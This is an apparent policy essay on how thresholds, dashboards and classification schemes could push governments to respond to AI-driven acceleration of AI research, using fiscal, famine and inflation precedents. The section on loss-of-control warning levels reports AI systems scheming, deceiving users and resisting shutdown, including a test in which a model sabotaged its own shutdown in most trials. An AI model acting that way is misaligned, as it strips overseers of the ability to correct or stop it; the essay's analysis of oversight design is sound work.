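In 1985 Congress tied automatic spending cuts to limits on the budget deficit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002*, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a deficit limit that fell each year to zero and left Congress to meet it through ordinary laws. If Congress failed, the president had to cancel spending across the board, which is called a sequester. Members hoped the prospect of such crude cuts would frighten them into choosing better ones.

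The limits were precise and public, and the response was automatic, so this was the kind of trigger many people want for AI. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit as revised in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

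Congress missed the limit every year, partly because a forecast rather than the final result triggered the cuts. After the October 15 deadline, Congress and the White House could spend as much as they liked for the rest of the fiscal year without triggering any cuts. From 1987 the White House budget office made the forecast, so one of the parties that wanted to avoid the cuts decided whether they were necessary.

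The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law* (1989) describes other ways officials made the deficit look smaller. The Pentagon moved a payday from October 1 to September 29, and the government paid farmers early. This shifted $4 billion of the deficit from the new fiscal year to the old one, which no longer counted. Congress needed $50 billion to rescue failed savings banks, so it spent up to $20 billion just before the fiscal year ended and put the other $30 billion in an agency outside the budget. Under the law's accounting, borrowing through that agency would make the 1990 deficit look about $13 billion smaller.

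AI companies could get around a limit on AI research automation in similar ways. They could move automated work to a subsidiary or contractor, reclassify research as product development, or delay a large project until after the inspection.

The cuts were also milder than they sounded. More than half of federal spending was exempt. When the president was about to order $16 billion of cuts in October 1989, most agencies had ignored the provisional cuts because they expected Congress to cancel them. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*, the only significant sequester before 2013 was in 1986.

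Ernest Hollings, one of the senators the act was named after, complained that Congress had turned it into "a shield to hide behind." If voters asked why the deficit was so large, members could answer that they had met the legal target. The act may still have done some good, since the deficit fell in 1987, though a tax reform also brought in unusual extra revenue that year. In 1990 Congress replaced the fixed deficit limits with caps on spending and a requirement that new programs pay for themselves. Congress controls its spending decisions, whereas the deficit also depends on the economy.

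Weaver notes that Swedish and German governments softened automatic pension cuts before elections but didn't abolish them. In the United States, Congress and President Obama created a new sequester in 2011, a set of automatic spending cuts that would take effect if a special committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, and the cuts went ahead in March 2013 after the two sides had delayed them for two months. Neither party wanted the cuts, and each said they were the other's idea.

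That was a partial success, because this time inaction led to the cuts instead of preventing them. But when the cuts sent air traffic controllers home without pay that April and delayed flights, Congress brought them back within a week. Other people who lost services waited much longer for help. If a trigger suspended AI training, a company with millions of customers could expect similar help, so the law would need to make such exceptions hard to grant.

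### Before and after AI crosses the line

With a single line, officials who wait can avoid blame until AI crosses it, and that may be most of the time that matters. Safeguards are slow to prepare, so officials ought to start well before AI reaches any level they consider dangerous. An official who has announced a line at 50% has an excellent excuse for doing nothing at 40%, even if AI went from 20% to 40% in six months. Setting the line at 20% would remove that excuse sooner, but it would also cause more false alarms and a longer quiet period afterwards.

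Crossing the line makes officials more likely to be blamed for not acting if they can't plausibly deny that it was crossed and everyone knows which of them has to respond. Whoever measures whether it was crossed should therefore have no stake in the result, unlike the White House budget office in the 1980s. If the line is set for "the world" or "the industry", every government can say that somebody else should act first. Morris couldn't say that, because she had promised her own resignation.

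A crossed line can also protect officials who do too little. Suppose a law requires the minister to order a report when AI does half of a company's research. If the minister orders one and disaster follows, the minister can say that the government did everything the law required. In the model, that might bring d back up to 0.9 for any stronger measure. Even if s stays at 0.5, the blame from doing no more is 2 and the blame from going further is 8, so the minister stops at the report. The same could happen with Anthropic's threshold if a government copied it into law, since the company had already planned most of the measures that follow from crossing it.

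An automatic response strong enough to matter changes the minister's position more than any of these details. If training stops unless the legislature votes to let it continue, waiting lets the pause go ahead, and the people who want to cancel it have to put their names to that decision. Legislators who might have to cast that vote will foresee this, so they will probably resist the law or ask for a line so high that they will have left office before AI reaches it.

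## Whether many indicators make inaction easier to justify

An official who wants to wait needs a reason that other people will accept. In the model of an official's choice, a few reassuring indicators halved the blame for missing a real danger, but that figure was invented. Critics of dashboards think the true reduction is large.

Suppose a minister gets mixed results: AI leads more of the research, reviewers catch more of the planted sabotage, and safety has a smaller share of the computing power. If the minister wants to wait, they can cite only the sabotage tests, or acknowledge all three results but claim that oversight was what mattered all along. They can also say that the company has shown officials reassuring confidential evidence.

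### One calm indicator among many

A longer list of indicators is more likely to contain a reassuring one. Suppose the danger is real and each indicator has an 80% chance of looking alarming. A government with one indicator has a 20% chance of a reassuring result. With three indicators, the chance of at least one reassuring result is 49%, and with 14 it is 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁴). The last two figures assume that the indicators are independent. Measures of the same research probably move together, which would lower both figures.

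Having many indicators also helps people who want to raise an alarm when there is no danger, since they can usually find one bad number. But waiting doesn't require a vote or a new law, so an excuse for waiting is easier to use than an excuse for acting.

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether politicians read all the evidence fairly. It surveyed Danish city councillors, who decide, among other things, whether private companies should provide public services. The researchers emailed all 2,445 councillors in November 2014, and 954 answered.

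Some councillors saw a table about two imaginary schools. One had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied against 77%, although the first had more satisfied parents. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors got this right, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labeled "public" and "private", or similar numbers about road maintenance. Those whose views on privatization best fitted the correct answer were right 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 38% to 61% for those whose views fitted it worst.

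In a further experiment the councillors compared two providers of physical rehabilitation, using a table with one row of results for each kind of injury. Some saw one row, some three and some five. The same provider did better in every row, by about 83% success to 75%. The researchers expected more rows to make the councillors' prior views matter less. Instead, when the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. In the paper's regression results, the gap was almost 50 points with only three rows. Supporters improved from 77% to 92% correct, while opponents stayed between 40% and 50%.

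Baekgaard and colleagues are cautious about this. The gap also widened when the public provider was better, but that could easily be chance, and a sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed no clear widening. The extra rows didn't persuade opponents, but didn't reliably make them do worse either.

This result is discouraging for government dashboards, though the experiment didn't test one directly. All the rows agreed and the question had a correct answer, so the councillors were misreading the evidence rather than picking the part they liked. Indicators that disagree would make that kind of picking easier. But the councillors who saw a single row were biased too, so cutting a dashboard down to one figure wouldn't have removed the bias. An announced line might help more, because nobody has to work out a percentage to learn that AI has crossed it, but the experiment didn't include one.

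The councillors also had long-standing opinions about privatization. Opinions about AI don't yet follow party lines nearly as closely, and Republicans and Democrats have sponsored safety bills together, so the bias may be weaker for now. *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, by Dahlmann and Petersen, who both worked on the Danish study, adds that evidence does eventually change political attitudes if it keeps coming, as it has on climate change. That change would probably come too late if the acceleration takes a year and a half.

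### Deciding afterwards what matters

Unlike the Danish tables, most dashboards have no right answer. In a related experiment, elected officials compared schools on two conflicting goals, test scores and pupils' well-being, so which school was better depended on which goal mattered more. *How Do Elected Officials Evaluate Performance?* (Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues, 2019; first published 2018, corrected 2019) found that officials fitted their priorities to their politics. Those who preferred public services gave more weight to whichever goal the public school did better on, while supporters of private provision gave more weight to whichever goal the private school did better on.

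These officials could read every number correctly and still reach the conclusion they started with. Governments could do the same with a dashboard for AI research. Suppose a government scores its concern about the speed of automation at 70 out of 100 and its concern about oversight at 20, and has said it will act if the overall score exceeds 40. With equal weights the score is 45, so it should act. If the minister decides that oversight deserves 65% of the weight, the score falls to 37.5 and the government can wait, even though no measurement has changed. If the government never published the weights, nobody can show that the minister changed them.

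Officials are sometimes right to change how much weight they give each indicator. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve had good reasons to stop relying on unemployment in 2014. To judge such a change fairly, we need to know whether the official would have made it if the results had pointed the other way. Researchers can test this by randomly swapping the labels on the schools and checking whether officials' priorities change to match. Voters can't run that test on their own government because they see only one set of results.

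In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information. Politicians also resisted this attempt to reduce bias more than members of the public did, perhaps because they have more practice at finding arguments. This weakens the case for "act or explain why not" rules, which governments often attach to a set of indicators.

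The school experiment concerned beliefs about who should run public services, but a minister deciding about AI may want to protect a national industry or avoid blame. Those motives could distort priorities more or less than ideology does. No legislature has yet had an official AI dashboard whose indicators it could reweight.

### Choosing not to know

People may also avoid finding out what an indicator would show. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Kuang, Dana and Weber gave people a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. Of the 19 people who faced that plain choice, about three-quarters picked the equal split, which suggests that most people care about fairness.

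Other participants knew their own payoff but not the stranger's. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking the $6 was also better for the stranger. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Of 32 people, 44% didn't click. Among those whose stranger had the original payoffs, 63% took the $6, compared with 26% when everyone could see the consequences. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) found the same pattern even when the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what, so the participants weren't just trying to look good to the people running the study.

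The blog post *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version, in which two people decided for a third. The third person got the bad outcome only if both chose selfishly, so either of them could have prevented it alone. About two-thirds chose selfishly, presumably because neither would be solely to blame. A company and its regulator are in a similar position if either could stop a dangerous training run.

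These were small groups playing for a few dollars, so the percentages don't carry over to governments, but the behavior probably does. A legislator who could demand a company's internal figures but doesn't can say afterwards that nobody knew. Not asking for the figures also takes less nerve than misreading them in public.

### Europe's deficit line and its scoreboard

For years, the European Union has assessed the same governments using both a single limit and a scoreboard of many indicators. Under rules from the 1990s, a member government's annual deficit should not exceed 3% of national output. Guy Abeille, a French budget official, later said that he and a colleague came up with the figure in less than an hour in 1981, with no theory behind it.

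Ireland and Spain were comfortably within the line in 2007, just before property crashes wrecked their public finances. So in 2011 the EU added the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure, which uses a scoreboard of indicators including private debt, house prices, trade balances and unemployment. By 2015 the scoreboard had 14 main indicators. Each has its own threshold, but no rule combines the results into an overall verdict. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chooses which countries to study more closely and then judges whether their imbalances are "excessive".

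Either system can lead to a formal corrective procedure and then, for countries that use the euro, to fines.

| | Deficit line | Imbalance scoreboard |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A deficit above 3%, with some exceptions | The Commission's reading of the indicators and a country study |
| Countries found in breach | 25 of 28 between 2002 and 2019 | About ten with "excessive" imbalances between 2012 and 2025 |
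| Countries put into the formal corrective procedure | 25 | None |
| Fines for the breach itself by the end of 2025 | None | None |

The EU's 3% deficit line, in the last row, has not been a success. In November 2003 the Commission wanted to increase the pressure on France and Germany, but the other finance ministers refused. The EU's highest court ruled in 2004 that the ministers had broken the procedure, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules. After the financial crisis they made fines harder to block. The new system was tested in 2016, when the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action but set their fines at zero. Spain paid about €19 million in a separate case because one of its regions had misreported its figures.

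Under the scoreboard system, the European Commission judged Italy's imbalances excessive every year from 2014 to 2023 but never proposed the corrective procedure. In a 2018 report, the European Court of Auditors considered the system generally well designed. But it found that the Commission had never recommended the corrective stage, even for countries whose imbalances had been excessive for years. It also found that outsiders could not easily tell how the Commission classified countries, and that the public knew little about the system. The auditors wanted clear criteria, and a public explanation whenever the Commission found excessive imbalances but did not recommend the corrective stage.

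Governments escaped punishment under both systems, but at different stages. Under the deficit line, they escaped after a published figure, a formal finding and a vote. Ministers had to meet to let France and Germany off in 2003, so that decision is well known. Under the scoreboard, governments escaped through a decision not to start proceedings. Ministers never had to vote to leave Italy alone, and the decision has no specific date.

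The line also seems to have affected budgets, even without fines. In 2018 Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found that European deficits clustered around 3%, with fewer very large deficits than they would have expected without the limit. They also found fewer surpluses, so the limit may have become a target for governments that could have borrowed less.

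Having one number explains at most part of this. A government controls its deficit much more directly than it controls house prices or private borrowing, so it makes more sense to order it to fix its deficit. The recession after 2008 also pushed nearly every country over the 3% deficit limit at once. The deficit rules obliged the Commission to write a report whenever a country went over the limit, while the imbalance rules left the formal procedure to its judgment. That obligation may explain more than the number of indicators does. The EU could have required the Commission to open a case whenever a country passed, say, six of the 14 thresholds, and anyone who wanted to stop the process would then have had to do so publicly.

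The deficit rules also came to involve more discretion. A single limit with enough exceptions needs as much interpretation as a scoreboard. The 2005 reform required officials to consider "other relevant factors", and later changes added allowances for reforms, investment and bad economic conditions. In a second report in 2018, on the budget rules that apply before a country reaches 3%, the auditors found that the Commission had used its flexibility so freely that several heavily indebted countries weren't moving towards their targets.

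### What METR could not publish

European governments argue over public statistics, but nobody outside the AI companies can look up how fast the companies' research is going. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on that question at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark results for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, headcount and records of how staff used AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

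Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

Because of the uncertainty, an official who wants a calm number could quote the 1.3, or the 1.1 at the bottom of METR's range for the benchmark trend. Someone who wants to raise alarm could quote Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. A legislator with ten minutes will not hear why this last figure measures something different, which Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*: a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

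Outside experts can't examine much of the evidence behind this dispute. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the assessment, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast training methods were improving, details of what might hold progress back, and forecasts. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it all together. Full publication wouldn't have produced an obvious answer, but it would have let other experts try to find one.

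Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the material was also commercially sensitive. The first reason is a serious one for anyone who worries about acceleration. If a company has found a much better training method, an honest public account of why its research is speeding up might give that method to everyone else. But a company can give the same reason for withholding almost anything, and outsiders cannot tell which deletions it really covers.

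METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, one of the three measures Anthropic had promoted in September, but the company dropped that check partway through. Bot Mutiny notes that METR disclosed that one of its team members had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR also recognized that it might lose future access if it criticized redactions, a risk that gives an evaluator some reason to be gentle even if nobody asks it to be.

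METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its conclusions depended on what was missing. Legislators who read the assessment therefore know that more evidence exists and roughly what kind it is, which removes part of their excuse for inaction. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Members who decline to do that are somewhat like the participants who didn't click the button, although a subpoena takes more effort than a click.

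Hidden evidence can be reassuring as well as alarming. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, the model was so far above the earlier trend that people wondered whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic attributed the gains to human researchers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that its interviews with those researchers were its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. The public therefore had to take a reassuring conclusion on trust in the spring and a worrying one in November. A government that can choose which to believe will probably find the reassuring one more convincing.

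### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives the company's reasons. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organization.

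Then, in an interview published on November 29, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Officials can accurately cite the same company to justify waiting, using the October report, or acting, using the interview published less than two months later.

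The statements don't have to contradict each other. Things may have changed in November. Or AI may be contributing a lot without raising the overall pace, if discoveries are getting harder and progress would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also be using "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean that AI helps build its successors, which has been true for some time. A company has reasons to sound calm in a report that regulators will read and excited in an interview that customers will read, but there is no evidence that this explains the difference.

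The capability index and the 88% measure different things, and neither would show which explanation is right. An index of results can't separate AI's contribution from everything else that affects them. The 88%, the share of code changes that needed a person, indicates little about speed, because steering might mean giving a single instruction or rewriting half of the code. DeepMind counted about 12% of code changes as needing nobody, while Anthropic reported in August that Claude did none of its measured research work with full autonomy. Yet METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, so someone who compared the two companies on autonomy alone would probably worry about the wrong one.

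This is a stronger reason to adopt common definitions than to use fewer indicators. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send officials and outside auditors standardized reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast progress is, and how companies decide to give AI more responsibility. With standard definitions, an official who prefers one company's less alarming figures would at least have to explain why the other company's don't count.

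### One hidden number

Supporters of dashboards can reply that most of the trouble at Anthropic came from secrecy, and that a single number would have been no better if the company had withheld the evidence for it. Anthropic's own threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, supports this argument. In August, the company put the acceleration below that threshold in the public version of its risk report, but Benzinga (2026) reported that it had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

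The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both reports described the same number, but most people saw the less worrying public description, which would have led them to think AI was on the safe side of the line. A reader of the private report would have thought it was about as likely as not to be somewhere near the line.

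A single clear line may make inaction even easier to justify. If the official answer has to be yes or no, a company at 1.97 can truthfully answer "no" without saying how close it is to the threshold. A dashboard that showed 1.97 with a range around it would have given the public more warning in August than the threshold did.

The press turned METR's findings into a single number anyway. AP (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary is fair and easy to understand, but it gave readers no way to check METR's verdict. The same would have been true if METR had measured only one thing.

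The objection about hidden evidence applies to both single lines and dashboards. The other two apply mainly to dashboards, because picking the calmest indicator or changing the weights requires more than one indicator. Officials with a single line can still dispute the measurement or move the line, as the deficit rules show, but they usually have to do so publicly.

Having many indicators can also make secrecy easier to get away with. A company that publishes 11 figures and withholds three can point to the 11 as proof of its openness, even if the three are the ones that matter. If it has promised to publish only one figure and doesn't, the omission is obvious. But a single figure is easier to fake, because there is nothing to compare it with. METR had several kinds of evidence to compare when it assessed Anthropic's acceleration. It could doubt that faster growth in computing power was the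 explanation because it had seen separate data on computing power, and it could treat the staff polls as weak evidence because it also had benchmark results.

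## Joining one headline to many indicators

A government can have both a headline and the measurements behind it if someone decides in advance how the measurements determine the headline. Aid agencies have done this for hunger since the 2000s. Their analysts collect figures on food, health and deaths, then use a published rule to assign one of five phases. The worst phase is called famine, a word people already understand.

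### How analysts classify hunger

Governments, UN agencies and charities rate hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). An area is in a phase when at least a fifth of its households are in that phase or a worse one. The malnutrition rates below come from USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2023), and Action Against Hunger's *What is famine* describes the conditions in plain words.

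| Phase | What households face | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minimal | Enough food without unusual sacrifices | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
| 2, stressed | Just enough food, but not other essentials | 5% to 10% | Under 0.5 |
| 3, crisis | Too little food, or enough only by giving up their livelihoods | 10% to 15% | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4, emergency | Large food gaps, or survival on emergency aid | 15% to 30% | 1 to 2 |
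| 5, famine | An extreme lack of food | 30% or more | 2 or more |

The classification of famine combines three indicators into one clear line. An area has to pass three thresholds before analysts call it a famine: a fifth of people face an extreme lack of food, 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or from malnutrition combined with disease. In a district of half a million people, that is 100 deaths a day.

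The rule has no weights for officials to change afterwards. But a single indicator below its threshold is enough to prevent a famine classification. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) explains that households can be in catastrophe while their area isn't in famine, for example because malnutrition or deaths haven't yet reached the threshold. Missing data has the same effect, because surveyors have to document all three conditions. The IPC therefore uses a separate category, "Famine Likely", for places where the available evidence points to famine but isn't enough to prove it.

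A working group in the country does the first analysis. National governments often lead these groups, and *Five levels of famine prevention* notes that this can cause problems because governments have a stake in the result. So any finding of famine goes to a Famine Review Committee of four to six independent experts, whose review usually takes two to three weeks. FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024) adds that the committee publishes its report, and that analysts can project a famine but can declare one only on current evidence. The declaration doesn't legally oblige anyone to act.

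### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

The UN declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia on July 20, 2011. Over the previous 11 months, a UN food security unit and FEWS NET, a famine warning network funded by the American government, had issued increasingly urgent warnings. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes these warnings as notable for their timing, number and quality. One warning, in March 2011, specifically mentioned famine.

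Donors did very little. Funding for south-central Somalia had fallen by half since 2008, and *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) found that aid didn't increase substantially until famine was declared. Agencies hadn't asked for more money, because they thought it was politically unrealistic. After the declaration, the UN roughly doubled the year's appeal, from about $530 million to about $1 billion, and donors eventually covered most of it. In early August, the American government relaxed anti-terrorism rules that had made charities afraid to work in areas held by al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled much of the south.

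About 258,000 people died, and UN News (2013) reports that around half were children under five. Oxfam's *Drought in Africa* puts about half of all the deaths in April and May, before the declaration. That share is plausible, but the early deaths were probably spread over a longer period. The Independent's *Somalia* gives a rate of 30,000 deaths a month by the time of the declaration, and two months at that rate would account for less than a quarter of the total. *Facing famine* concludes that mortality had probably peaked before the UN declared famine, and that the declaration then mobilized a large response.

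By July, other things had changed besides the use of the word "famine". British charities had launched a joint television appeal on July 8, and refugees were arriving in Kenya in large numbers. Before July, aid had also faced obstacles other than the lack of a declaration. The World Food Programme, the UN's main food agency, had left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food, and al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. Seal and Bailey blame the politics of the war more than any fault in the warnings. A declaration in March would have saved lives only if it had also led the people blocking aid to let it through.

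Still, the timing of the money is hard to explain without the declaration. An official Australian evaluation, DFAT's *The Australian response*, found that many people died before funding rose significantly in response to the declaration, and that large relief programs started even later. Waiting for a declaration also became a habit. CARE International's *The mathematics of crisis* argues that agencies have to wait for one to get money they could have used better earlier, and that people treat its absence as an excuse for inaction. A minister can use an uncrossed line as the same excuse. The famine scale has a Phase 3 and a Phase 4 below the line, but most donors acted as if the only two readings were famine and no famine.

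### Somalia again, and Gaza

Somalia came close to famine again in 2017, and this time donors acted early. Analysts warned in January and February that famine was possible if the spring rains failed. By midyear, agencies were getting food or cash to about three million people a month. Nobody declared a famine, and a later statistical study estimated about 45,000 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, less than a fifth of the earlier toll.

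The 2017 response is the best evidence that people can act on a warning before the famine threshold is crossed. It is weaker evidence that they would act without hearing the word "famine", because the warnings used it, the UN had declared a famine in South Sudan that February, and officials remembered 2011. Aid workers also had better access and could send cash by mobile phone. The response was still far from complete, since 45,000 people died in a crisis that never reached the top of the scale. In 2022 Somalia again avoided a declaration, and researchers estimated 43,000 excess deaths in that year alone.

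On August 22, 2025, the Famine Review Committee confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Everyone understood the finding, but Israel's government called the report false and accused the analysts of lowering the standard for famine. The analysts had used a threshold of 15% of children with dangerously thin upper arms instead of 30% underweight for their height. The IPC replied that its rules had long allowed the arm measurement where surveyors can't weigh and measure children properly. Deaths were harder to establish. Recorded deaths from hunger were well below the famine threshold, but the committee inferred from partial records and expert judgment that the true number had passed it.

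Money could do little in Gaza, because Israel controlled the crossings. Much more aid entered after a ceasefire in October, and in December the IPC found no area still in famine. The IPC's earlier finding of famine may have added to the pressure for a ceasefire, but nobody can separate its effect from the other pressures on the two sides.

A famine-style classification for AI research might require three things at once: AI leads most of the research at a company, the company's progress has at least doubled in pace, and its reviewers miss more than a third of the sabotage that testers plant. These thresholds are invented, but the structure would give the public one word and specialists three measurements. A small outside committee would decide when the classification applied. As with famine, nobody would have to respond to the declaration unless a law required someone to, and a company could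 dispute the test or withhold the data. A "likely" category would give companies less reason to be secretive, because the committee could still issue a finding when a company had redacted most of the evidence.

The classification would also share the worst fault of the famine classification, because two of its conditions, like the famine death rate, describe what has already happened. Anthropic admitted in October 2026 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

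### Money that a forecast releases

Seal and Bailey wanted to take some of these decisions away from politicians. Among other reforms, they suggested funds that pay out when a warning reaches a level everyone agreed on beforehand. The UN's emergency fund now has a program for this kind of "anticipatory action", and *Humanitarian management of drought needs better water security data* describes how agencies also use thresholds to release money for drought.

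The best-studied case is the 2020 flood on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Before the monsoon, the UN and its partners agreed that agencies would get ready if a long-range forecast showed high water, and that a fund would release money if a five-day forecast showed the river passing the official danger level by a set margin. Both forecasts came in July. The fund released about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent 23,434 households about $53 each by mobile phone, mostly before the water peaked.

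Economists led by Ashley Pople compared these households with similar ones that the program had meant to pay but couldn't, mainly because of problems with registration and phone accounts. Families who got the money were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less at high cost. The payments weren't assigned at random, so some of the difference may be because families with working accounts were already different from those without. The study also mainly compares families who got cash with families who got none, so it is better evidence that the money helped than that its timing did.

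In this design, a model's forecast effectively serves as the declaration, and the fund has already promised to respond. Officials take little risk, since a false alarm costs a few million dollars and leaves poor families with some extra cash. Stopping work at an AI company would cost far more, so forecasts would need to be much better before anyone let them trigger a halt automatically. But a government could use the same method for cheap first steps. A forecast that AI will soon lead half of a company's research could release money for outside evaluators, or double the number of inspectors, without any official having to announce a danger.

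Automatic funding depends on an accurate model. Malawi paid a premium of nearly $5 million to an African Union agency for drought insurance for the 2015–16 season. The rains failed and more than six million people needed food aid, but the insurer's model put the number affected at only about 20,000 because it was based on a slower-growing type of maize than most farmers had planted. After months of argument, the insurer corrected the model and paid about $8 million, long after families needed it. The failure came from a wrong assumption in a formula the experts had agreed on, not from evasion. A perplexity limit would similarly have missed the progress that came from later stages of training.

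### Warning levels for loss of control

The closest AI equivalent of the famine scale comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list signs of an attack in advance and then watch for them. They define loss of control as an AI system departing so far from its limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

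They propose watching for seven signs. An AI system may scheme, manipulate vulnerable people, deceive its users, resist shutdown or correction, or acquire resources without permission. It may also pursue a goal that only looked right in training, or lose its good behavior gradually as people use it. Six levels turn these signs into a verdict:

| Level | Evidence that would put AI there |
|---|---|
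| 0, baseline | None of the signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern of incidents across different uses, two or more signs in the same system, or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
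| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The scale also marks a point beyond which operators can't restore a system to a safe state without destroying something. This helps legislators tell which problems can wait for a better law.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to name the current level, but their evidence suggests that it is at least Level 2 on their criteria, because they write that all seven signs have appeared in research and in deployed systems. How much higher it is remains unclear. In one laboratory test they describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, which counts as Level 1 because it happened in a test. If a model concealed what it was doing, escaped from a test and took over a real server, one analyst could find three signs in a single case and call it Level 4, while another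 could call it Level 1 or 2 because it was an isolated incident during testing. Under the famine scale, such disagreements go to a committee. The chapter on AI levels doesn't say who decides or assign a response to each level, so nobody in particular has to respond. A company could keep the level down by classifying an incident as a test.

In 2002 the United States tried a five-color scale like this for terrorism. The government never lowered the national level to either of the two lowest colors. Officials who lower the level will be blamed if they turn out to be wrong, so it is safer for them to leave it at yellow, the middle level. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colors with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a set date. Levels for AI would need a similar time limit, such as a rule that each one lapses after six months unless a committee gives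 reasons for renewing it.

Loss of control is also a different problem from AI research automation. If obedient AI agents did nearly all of a company's research, the company could remain at Level 0 while its progress became too fast for a government to follow. A scale for research automation would need its own criteria.

### A duty to respond or explain

A government could instead leave the indicators separate and set rules for what officials must do when one of them changes. Under a respond-or-explain rule, each indicator has a published threshold. When an indicator passes its threshold, a named minister has to tell the legislature within, say, 30 days what the government will do, or why it will do nothing. Seal and Bailey suggest something close to this for famine. They ask donor governments to publish guidelines on when they will pay for relief, so that people can hold those governments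 to account.

Britain has used such a rule for inflation since 1997. If inflation moves more than one percentage point from its target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank will do and how long it will take. The first letter came in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1% against a target of 2%. The letters carry no penalty, and they didn't stop inflation from reaching 11.1% in October 2022. But the government's statisticians publish the inflation figure, so the Bank can't avoid writing a letter by ignoring it.

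A duty to explain constrains a government more if the law specifies what the explanation must contain. Britain's Climate Change Act requires ministers to tell Parliament how they will meet their emissions budgets. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's strategy was unlawful, partly because it didn't show how much its policies would cut emissions, and ministers had to write another. The court ruled against their next plan in 2024. The judges checked whether the explanation met the standard Parliament had set, but didn't choose climate policy themselves.

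With a dashboard of AI indicators, a minister's easiest excuse is to talk only about those still below their thresholds. This rule would prevent that by requiring the minister to explain whichever indicator had passed its threshold. Ministers could still give bad explanations, and there is reason to expect some, because Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians who must justify themselves rely more on what they already believe. It would help to require the minister to state what result would change the government's mind, since the next report could then show whether it had happened.

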